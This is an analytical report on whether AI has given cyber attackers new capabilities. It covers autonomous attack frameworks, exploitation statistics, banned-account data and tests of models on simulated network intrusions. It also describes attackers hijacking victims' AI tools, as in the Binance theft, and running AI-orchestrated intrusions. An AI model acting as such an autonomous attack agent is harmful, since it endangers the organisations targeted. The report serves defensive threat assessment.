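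ARTEX matters more for its availability to other attackers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which attackers stole data, and Microsoft has linked ARTEX to another group. The tool's author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the withdrawal.

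Google's strongest claim about autonomy concerns a different framework, exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, works out what the fix repaired, then writes an exploit and launches it. Skilled attackers have long studied fixes this way. What is new is that nobody had to approve any step. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen such a system used against real targets.

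What exploit_agent achieved is less clear. Google found it on an exposed server that also held victims' data and other attack scripts, so attackers may have stolen some of the data with those scripts instead. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said attackers had used the system to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Computer science professor Craig Costello, quoted in the same article, described it more cautiously as a system "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

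The identity of the operators is equally uncertain. Google bases its view that they speak Russian on comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like something an AI coding assistant would write for the person it was helping. If so, the comment shows which language that person used and suggests that AI wrote part of the framework, but it reveals little about the person's skill. The verdict has to stay unresolved because an expert would have gained speed from exploit_agent, while somebody who could not have written the exploits would have gained wider access.

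The attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, are easier to judge. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in it in late August 2026, before a fix existed. Within a day of disclosure, researchers used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another attacker hit hundreds of organisations, probably with AI-built exploits. Riley reports that the intruder gained administrator control of one network within minutes. The flaws were public by then and people could have written the exploits without AI, so AI gave the later attacker an efficiency gain. That gain mattered because many victims had not yet installed the fix.

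### The Binance theft

Some attackers now use their victims' AI. SecurityBrief described an intrusion in which someone used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more computing power. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the victim paid for the AI, but the attackers used it as they would have used their own.

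In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

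If Segal is right, the hijacked tool was a weak point in the target, like a badly protected server, and the theft is almost no evidence of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities. The best baseline is what the same attackers had done elsewhere. In February 2025 the FBI blamed the same North Korean operation for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, so it could already carry out enormous thefts. The Binance theft was four times as large, but the sum depends heavily on how much money the victim kept within reach.

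The case therefore belongs in none of the three classes. Counting it as an "AI-enabled attack" would add billions of dollars to the apparent damage from AI misuse, although its lesson is mainly about how much access companies give their own AI tools. The case also depends on Binance's account of its own failure, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to stress how patient and sophisticated the thieves were.

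### Who gained most

| Case | What AI did | Likely alternative without it | Main gap in the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Most steps of attacks on about 30 organisations | More staff or more time | Outsiders could check very little | Efficiency gain |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands during the attack | Commands written in advance | Whether the model improved the results | Efficiency gain at most |
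| PROMPTSPY | Read the screen and chose where to tap | Instructions for each expected layout | Victims, if any | Unresolved |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Wrote the exploit, perhaps found the flaw | Reading the code or buying an exploit | The criminals' earlier record | Unresolved |
| GTG-20006 | Rebuilt malware after detection | Programmers doing it by hand | Speed and success of the rebuilding | Efficiency gain |
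| GTG-10007 | Searched for flaws around the clock | A much larger research team | Size of the group | Probably wider access |
| GTG-50029 | Helped one person attack 42 targets | Fewer targets over a longer time | The activist's earlier skill | Wider access |
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX | Ran many intrusions in parallel | More operators or more time | How many break-ins succeeded | Efficiency gain |
| exploit_agent | Turned fixes into exploits and launched them | An expert comparing the code | Who ran it and what it achieved | Unresolved |
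| PaperCut, after disclosure | Probably built the exploits | Exploits written by people | How much the speed added | Efficiency gain |
| Binance theft | Served as a way in, because attackers hijacked it | Other methods, as at Bybit | Binance's own account is the main source | None of the three |

The verdicts follow the attackers' resources more closely than the sophistication of their AI. GTG-20006 had a more elaborate system than the lone activist, but it gained fewer new capabilities because it started with more resources. This fits CSIS's argument that mid-tier attackers gain most from AI. They know enough to choose a target, give sensible instructions and notice when a model has made something up, but they lack staff or specialist knowledge. Complete beginners may not have the judgement to do these things, and the best state groups already have the staff.

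Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, for example, often did not understand the systems they had broken into and let AI handle the details. After breaching one software company, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. These experienced thieves knew what they wanted and how to demand money for it, but they no longer had to learn each victim's systems.

Other observers describe a similar gain. Costello told Information Age that government-backed attackers keep an edge in long, targeted operations, while AI lets smaller criminal groups do work that might otherwise have required a specialist. Huntress (2026), a security firm that mostly sees ordinary intrusions, wrote that AI was turning "mediocre operators into script factories" without changing the course of an attack. The firm was describing a criminal who entered a network in a familiar way and then mapped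 it with a custom-made tool.

The pattern could partly reflect which cases are detected and published. Publishers choose notable cases, so a report is unlikely to include a beginner who used AI and failed, or one who stole only a library's membership list. A state group that runs its own models on its own computers leaves no account for a developer to examine. Mid-tier attackers who succeed using commercial services are the easiest to notice, so they would dominate published cases even if beginners or elite groups were gaining just as much.

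None of the cases is a confirmed new attack. But investigators can seldom show that nobody could have done the same thing without AI, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that none was new. The malware-rebuilding loop and the hundreds of parallel intrusions come closest. If GTG-20006 could replace its tools within minutes of every detection, for months and against many security products at once, no team of programmers could have matched it, and the case would count as a new attack.

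The evidence for wider access is stronger but comes from few sources. Both cases in the table depend on Anthropic's interpretation of its own users' activity, and no one outside the company knows how skilled the attackers were to begin with. If the lone activist were a professional security tester with ten years' experience, much of the campaign would look like an efficiency gain, though that experience alone would not explain the 42 targets in a month.

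## Signs defenders can measure in attacks

Defenders who don't know an attacker's past can still look for changes in statistics across many attacks, since a change in attackers' abilities should affect them. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a new capability exists than if it does not. Several popular statistics barely meet this definition, because they would change just as much if the same attackers worked faster.

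### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first known use in an attack. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, which counts from when the software's maker publishes a fix. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists them as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025.

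A negative average time from fix to exploitation means attackers used at least one flaw before a fix existed. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 5 days after the fix and a fifth flaw 60 days before it. The average is minus 8 days, although owners had five days to install four of the five fixes. The average can fall because attackers turn published fixes into attacks faster or because zero-days make up more of the cases.

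The security company VulnCheck catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It measures time from when a flaw appears in CVE, the public numbering system for software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's median as 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. This is consistent with Mandiant's figure because the two firms track different flaws from different starting points, and a few very early zero-days pull an average down but hardly affect a median.

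Time to exploit falls when AI makes attackers faster, but it might not change at all when AI lets more people attack. It records only the first attacker to use each flaw, who was probably quick already. If AI let five hundred beginners exploit the same flaw a week later, the figure would stay the same. A more informative measure would be how many groups exploit a flaw in its first week, and how many of them had never used such a new flaw before.

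Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts the groups that exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software soon after its disclosure in early 2026. According to The Record, Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days and five more within seven days. An AI research agent had found the flaw. Counts for similar flaws in earlier years would help show whether six groups in a week is unusual.

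AI cannot explain most of the long decline. Mandiant's figure had already halved by 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT. Public exploit code also speeds attackers up. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a CrowdStrike finding that 88 percent of attacks for which such code was available began within 48 hours of its publication. A surge in newly published flaws can also lower the median by itself, because more of the flaws available to attackers are recent.

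Although the median fell, very fast exploitation had not become more common, at least up to June 2026. In VulnCheck's data, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, which Garrity found to be in line with 2024 and 2025.

Time to exploit still matters for deciding how fast to install fixes. According to xm4ch1ne, organisations take about 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws, and this has improved little. Since June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has required federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

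### Zero-days and who uses them

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They saw the annual total settling between 60 and 100. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month from January to August 2026, and calls the increase marginal. But that makes about 88 in eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025. If that pace lasts, the 2026 total will be around 130, well above Google's usual range.

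If AI only makes existing researchers faster, the number of zero-days used in attacks will rise, but the same kinds of actor will be using them. If AI also helps more groups find zero-days, gangs that used to wait for public exploit code should begin to exploit flaws they found themselves.

Google attributed 42 of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of actor. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) attributes 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, and 15 to state espionage groups, including probable cases. That leaves nine for all other actors. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) counts only firm attributions, with 15 for the vendors and 12 for the state groups.

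A count of nine is small enough that it could easily become six or twelve the following year by chance alone, but a rise to thirty would be hard to explain that way. Even then, an analyst would need to know whether the new users found the flaws or bought them. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the price of a browser zero-day exploit at between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, which a rich ransomware gang can afford.

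Criminals already had access to zero-days before 2026. VulnCheck found that 56.4 percent of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first came to light through zero-day attacks, and that about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Other attackers may have used some of these flaws before the ransomware gangs did. Still, it was not unusual for a gang to have a private exploit in 2025, so finding a gang with one in 2026 is weak evidence of a new capability.

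The total can also change because investigators get better at catching zero-days. In more than half of the 2025 cases, the attacker is not named. The total leaves out attackers who stay hidden, which is a serious gap if AI helps attackers find flaws that nobody else is looking for.

### The number and share of flaws that attackers exploit

VulnCheck counted 100,222 security flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new ones with AI's help. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

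If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, defenders face twice as many exploited flaws, even though each new flaw is no more likely than before to be exploited. In round numbers, 1.4 percent of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400.

The true increase was probably smaller, because the share was higher in 2025. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 newly exploited flaws that year, about 1.8 percent of 48,150. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's count for 2026 as 1,363 by mid-November, 54 percent more than in all of 2025.

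Other counts also rose, but by different amounts.

| Count of newly exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, to June | 884 in the year | 495 in six months | 12% |
| Google, to August | 127 in the year | 141 in eight months | 67% |
| CISA's list, to 27 November | 224 | 324 | 45% |
| VulnCheck, to 13 November | 884 in the year | 1,363 in ten and a half months | 78% |

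The CISA figures come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The figure of 224 seems to cover the same months of 2025, since VulnCheck counted 245 CISA additions for the whole year.

VulnCheck's two 2026 figures are hard to reconcile. If its catalogue had added 495 flaws by June and a total of 1,363 by mid-November, the monthly pace more than doubled over the summer and autumn. Yet Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, listed only 674 for the first eight months. Attacks may have surged in the autumn, but Martin reported in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of fixes. The larger figure may also follow a different counting rule. A safer estimate is that the number of exploited flaws rose by between a tenth and three quarters.

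The rise may reflect a new capability, or defenders may be finding more flaws. A hypothetical gang might read every new announcement of a flaw in website software and attack whatever looks easy. If researchers published twice as many easy flaws, the gang would use more of them without becoming more capable. It would be a bigger change if the gang started finding flaws itself, because it would no longer depend on other people's announcements.

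VulnCheck's data allow a rough test of whether attackers have become much better at finding flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23.4 percent of the 495 flaws, or about 116, on or before the day of publication. In 2025 the share was 29 percent of 884, or about 128 per half-year. The number should have risen if attackers had become much better, but it fell slightly. The test is imperfect because a fix sometimes appears before the CVE entry, so some of these flaws were not zero-days.

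Google's figures are less reassuring because they show zero-days rising, but known flaws account for more of the growth in exploited flaws. Subtracting zero-days from the monthly total leaves 2.5 known flaws a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and fixes than to search for new zero-days. As with exploit_agent, whether this counts as a faster attack or a new capability would depend on who was doing it.

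Flaws that AI is known to have found do not seem especially attractive to attackers. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them let an attacker run code on the victim's machine remotely. Yet Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's published flaws and reports that attackers had exploited two of them. These figures cover only flaws with a recorded AI contribution, which must be a small fraction of those AI helped find if it helped find most of the year's total. Some of the flaws are also recent, and attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

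The evidence up to June fits more flaw-finding by defenders and a modest efficiency gain better than it fits a new ability to find flaws. The evidence since June is unclear. Counting flaws rather than attackers would also miss the most likely form of wider access. If a thousand beginners learned to exploit the same ten flaws, the catalogue would grow by ten at most.

The share of published flaws that are exploited is even less informative than the count. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises only the number of published flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, adds that the organisations issuing the numbers have been clearing backlogs and that there is more software. The exploited and published figures also cover different sets of flaws. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities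 grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives 422 exploited flaws among those published in 2025, so more than half of VulnCheck's 884 were older.

The count of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, because it rises when more of them are recorded. VulnCheck added a major new source of reports in 2025 and set up decoy computers, and both detect attacks that would previously have been missed. Organisations that specialise in the website software WordPress also began issuing many more CVE numbers for its add-ons, and Garrity links much of the growth since 2024 to this.

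### Time from first access to spread

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intrusions was 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. It fell by about a quarter in both 2023 and 2024, and by 40 percent in 2025. AI may have contributed to the steeper fall in 2025, but the average was already falling before then.

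Efficiency gains should shorten breakout time, but wider access could lengthen the average. Suppose that 20 of 100 intruders used to get beyond the first machine, taking 30 minutes on average. With AI's help, another 40 manage it, but they take three hours. The average rises to 130 minutes, although three times as many victims now have an intruder moving through their network. Defenders should therefore also record what share of intruders get past the first machine, and whether those who do had to deal with systems that ordinary tools do not cover.

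Attacks can spread very fast without AI. NotPetya spread automatically in 2017, and an intruder with a valid administrator password may need only a minute or two. The average time to spread can also fall when defenders catch more of the slow intruders before they spread, because the figures then include fewer slow cases.

### Victims handled at once by one operator

Nobody publishes a regular count of how many victims one operator handles at a time. The available figures come from single cases, such as a server running ARTEX that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or a lone activist who had 42 targets in a month.

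The number of victims is informative only if each one needed separate attention. The Morris worm hit thousands of computers in a night because it did the same thing to each. An operator who reads each victim's documents, adapts to each network and writes each ransom demand has traditionally managed only a few victims at a time.

If this kind of work takes a person one full day per victim, an operator without AI could attack 11 organisations in 11 days, and attacking 200 in that time would take about 18 people. An intelligence service can find 18 people, so AI would make its work more efficient. A gang of three probably cannot, so 200 victims in 11 days would suggest that AI had removed a labour constraint. This indicator therefore works much better for small groups than for large ones.

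Even states may reach a point where the work is unmanageable without AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse flaws and test exploits. The resulting collection would reportedly be impractical to manage without AI. However, "impractical" may only mean expensive, and the number of exploits attackers have tested does not measure how many victims they have reached.

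Analysts can overestimate this indicator by counting attempted attacks as victims, which is an easy mistake to make with the ARTEX campaign. Several people may also share one server, so investigators should look for overlapping working hours or different habits before assuming it has a single operator.

### Attacks beyond the attacker's known means

An attack that requires more skill than the attacker has is the most direct sign of wider access. Efficiency gains should produce few such attacks, because they only speed up work the attacker could already do.

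To use this indicator, an analyst needs separate estimates of the attack's difficulty and the attacker's means. Difficulty is easier to estimate. The analyst can ask whether public exploit code existed, whether the target used unusual systems, and how long an expert would have needed. It helps if the person rating the difficulty does not know who the attacker was or whether AI was involved, since either could influence the rating.

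The attacker's means are harder to establish, and a little more information can change the assessment. In Google's zero-day case of May 2026, criminals had an exploit for an unknown flaw, which looked like a possible mismatch. But The Next Web quotes Google as saying the group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Such a group probably had money and contacts, so AI may have been convenient but not necessary. The case remains unresolved because that record doesn't show that the group's members could find flaws themselves.

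Uneven quality within one attack can also be a clue. SiliconANGLE reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their exploit. A strong exploit used clumsily might come from someone whose tools are better than their skills, but it might also come from someone who bought the exploit or from a competent team in a hurry.

An attack that seems beyond a group's known skill can have explanations other than AI. The group may have used a leaked tool, as attackers did with EternalBlue in 2017, or recruited a skilled member. Investigators may also have misidentified the attacker, since an experienced group that changes its name can look like a gifted beginner. One such attack is therefore a reason to investigate. Several by unrelated groups within a few months would be much stronger evidence, because the groups are unlikely to have all hired experts at once. A new criminal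 tool could still explain them.

### Traces of AI authorship

Investigators often recognise AI-written code by its style, as Google did with the exploit of May 2026. Models are trained on large amounts of teaching material and tend to write code that resembles it. The exploit had detailed help menus, which a criminal writing a private tool has little reason to add.

Such traces do not show that the attacker needed the model. If nine in ten criminal programmers used AI, including those who could manage without it, nine in ten of their programs might contain traces, whether AI gave them a new capability or just saved them time. Defenders could not use the traces to tell these two cases apart, because they would be equally common in both.

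AI-written exploit code may not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of publicly posted exploit code. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and the reviewers most often reject a collection because it contains no exploit code at all. An analyst who judged attackers' abilities by the growing volume of this material would be counting many fakes. The old link between public exploit code and attacks is also weaker, since a published "exploit" is now less likely to be usable.

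Coding style is likely to become less useful as a sign of AI use. Attackers can ask a model to rewrite code in a different style, and better models should invent fewer severity scores. More ordinary programmers are also using AI, so traces of it in a tool may only show that the author works like everyone else. The number of AI-written tools that investigators report next year could therefore fall because attackers hide the traces better, or rise simply because AI is more common.

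Records of how attackers worked are much better evidence than the style of comments in their code, which can't show that an operator needed AI. Some attackers have left transcripts on exposed servers, and malware that queries a model while running has to contain instructions for doing so. A transcript could show an operator failing at a step for two days, asking a model for help and succeeding within the hour. That would be evidence that the operator needed AI. Investigators seldom find such transcripts, and finding them depends on attackers' mistakes.

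### Ranking the indicators

The ranking below puts most weight on how well each indicator distinguishes a new capability from an efficiency gain. An indicator that appears early but can't distinguish them doesn't help defenders tell whether attackers have gained a new capability.

| Rank | Indicator | Separates the two? | How early? | How easily does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks beyond the attacker's known means | Well, if the attacker's past is known | Possibly with the first case | Fairly easily, through bought tools or mistaken identity |
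| 2 | Victims handled at once by one operator | Well for small groups, poorly for states | During or soon after a campaign | Fairly easily, if attempts count as victims |
| 3 | Zero-days by kind of user | Moderately | Late, often after a year | Moderately, because many cases have no named user |
| 4 | Time from first access to spread | Poorly, better with the share of intruders who get past the first machine | Within weeks | Easily, through stolen passwords and ordinary scripts |
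| 5 | Time to exploit | Poorly, better with the number of new groups in the first week | Within days or weeks | Easily, because definitions differ |
| 6 | Number and share of flaws exploited | Poorly | Months late | Very easily, especially the share |
| 7 | Traces of AI authorship | Hardly at all | With the first sample | Very easily |

The first two signs could reasonably be swapped, since the number of victims is easier to check than a person's skill but applies to fewer cases. Zero-days would rank higher if investigators could identify who used more of them, and would be a faster sign if Google published the breakdown by user every quarter.

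Most of the indicators that defenders can collect automatically are in the lower half of the table, but they can still help analysts decide where to look. If time to exploit suddenly drops for one kind of software, an analyst can check who is attacking it and whether those groups have done anything similar before. This check requires records of what those groups could do, preferably from before they began using AI. A security firm that deletes case files after two years may lose the evidence it needs to recognise a new capability.

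## Signs AI developers can see in account data and model tests

AI developers can sometimes see evidence that a security firm's old case files lack, because people's requests to a model reveal much about what they already know and what they need explained. Account data also show what some attackers are attempting now. Developers and government institutes can test a model before attackers have it, and the results suggest what a larger number of attackers might be able to do in a few months.

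### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excluded banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised each account holder's activity, identified the methods and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in the edition then in use and 482 of its techniques and sub-techniques.

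Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks. In 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3 percent), they used it to develop malicious software, and in 64.7 percent they used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) involved lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Criminals wrote and disguised malware long before language models existed, so these totals are consistent with attackers who had only become more efficient.

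Over the year, the work shifted slightly towards live intrusions. Guru and colleagues saw 12 percent less development of attack tools and 8.6 percent less phishing in the second six months than in the first. Searches for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. An attacker usually has to be inside a network to do either.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose much more, from 33 to 56 percent. The rating is a score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the way of using it could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. Because Anthropic adds these scores instead of multiplying them, an attacker with 30 points for intent and skill, 30 for the model's contribution and none for consequences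 scores 60 rather than zero. The total measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues explain, so the share of risky accounts could rise without any additional victims.

The share of riskier accounts could also rise because Anthropic got better at catching people, which the team accepts as a partial explanation. Suppose the company caught 33 riskier and 67 less risky accounts in the first half of the year. If better detection raised the number of riskier accounts to 85 in the second half and the other group stayed at 67, the riskier share would rise from 33 to 56 percent even though attackers had not changed. The scoring method also gives more points for agentic coding tools, so a general move to such tools might raise scores, although the team found no significant difference in risk between people who used different tools.

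### Why orchestration marks the dangerous accounts

Technical skill and the number of techniques an attacker commands, which analysts have traditionally used to judge attackers, were weak predictors of risk in Anthropic's data. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which five years ago might have suggested a mature and well-funded group, and several low-risk accounts used it for more than 30.

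The Chinese espionage group of 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. It stood out because it had built an orchestration system, in which the AI linked the stages of an attack and chose its next steps without waiting for instructions.

ATT&CK had an entry for every step the group's AI took, but none for an AI system that directs a whole attack, changes course partway through, selects its own targets or acts without human intervention. An investigator who recorded only the ATT&CK entries would have struggled to tell this campaign from dozens of medium-risk ones.

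A developer can use signs of orchestration to decide which accounts to examine, but they don't prove a new capability, because the espionage group could have hired more people instead. The team also observed that, in the second half of the year, more people of low and middling skill were using models in live operations and not only to prepare. This is more relevant because it would be wider access if those operations succeeded. The study gives no figures for how many such people there were or how many reached their goal.

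Two problems also limit what we can conclude from the weak correlation between skill and risk. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it could grade an expert who writes short, careless prompts as a beginner. The sample also contains only people whom Anthropic caught. If Anthropic mostly notices users who are either skilled or doing something alarming, that selection alone would weaken the correlation, even if skilled attackers were much more dangerous in the population as a whole.

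A developer could use the same records to count, each year, the cases in which an account holder tried a step and failed, or plainly did not understand it, and their agent then completed that step against a real victim. This count would be better evidence of wider access to new capabilities than the number of bans or the average risk score.

### Simulated network attacks

Developers can use tests to find warning signs in a model before anyone outside the company has used it, when there is no outside account data to check. This works only if the tests cover something that limits attackers, which Google DeepMind's bottleneck method is meant to ensure.

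AISI tests models on short tasks and on cyber ranges. The short tasks have four levels, from problems for technically minded people with little security experience to ones for specialists with ten years of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

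In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each complete run took 32 steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. An intruder who gets that far may or may not find anything worth stealing, depending on the victim.

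The range soon became too easy for newer models. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with separate corporate, management and research areas |
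| Way in | A planted chain of 32 steps | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Running on the machines |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Models that finished | Claude Mythos Preview first, in 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |
| Cost | About $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra |

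The models began with a connection to the Zero Energy network but no login, and their goal was administrative control of the research area. They received no hints. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This matters more for wider access than the speed does, because many attackers can follow instructions but can't do research when the instructions fail.

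GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly finished the older range, yet it never solved Zero Energy. A test that records only success or failure can therefore go from all failures to all successes between one model and the next, without warning. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer", according to Constantin. Twelve successes out of twelve also leave some doubt about reliability, because a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of the same result.

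The lack of defenders is the biggest reason not to apply the result directly to real companies. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, and a security team that answered alarms at night would have had most of that time to stop it. But if a company's team worked only office hours, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would be over by half past nine on Saturday morning, before the team returned to work.

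Other features of Zero Energy limit the comparison. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards. The simulation had no cloud services, and no real users whose carelessness might have made the attack easier.

Another outside tester, the company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 percent and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is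 for a model.

### Why the NCSC spoke of a step change

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC called them "a significant step up in cyber capability". A month earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said, as Martin reported, that the risk was rising because people could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter in the agency's annual review, forecast that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' "speed, scale and efficiency". The agency's tone changed strikingly, but its subject also changed, from attackers in November to models in December.

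KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the NCSC's assessment that the latest models can find and take a complicated route through a network that follows many good practices. Because many British organisations have weaker defences, the agency considers it "possible" and "perhaps likely" that the models could break into some proportion of the country's company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. It also expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027, so organisations have limited time to prepare.

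The NCSC therefore wants organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to fix the rest within hours, not days.

The step from a simulated network to real ones is the least certain part of the argument. The NCSC warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. "Perhaps likely" is not a term on the government's probability yardstick, so it shouldn't be converted into a percentage. But the case for acting early doesn't require much certainty. A company that needs a year to replace an old internet-facing system has to start before attackers can exploit it easily, because waiting for a rise in attacks to confirm the forecast would leave too little time.

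### A new capability in the laboratory

A clearer case of an ability without a known attacker came four days later. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly.

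The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which governments adopted to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

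The weaknesses that two companies found in widely used cryptographic algorithms are a better candidate for a new attack than any of the reported intrusions. Cryptographers test such algorithms for years and publish what they find, so weaknesses that all of them missed are strong evidence of ability beyond the usual human effort. The companies worked independently, which makes a lucky accident less likely. An intelligence agency may already have known about the weaknesses and kept quiet, or human researchers may have found them eventually. Because there is no known misuse, an analyst should record a new capability in the laboratory and leave the verdict on attackers unchanged.

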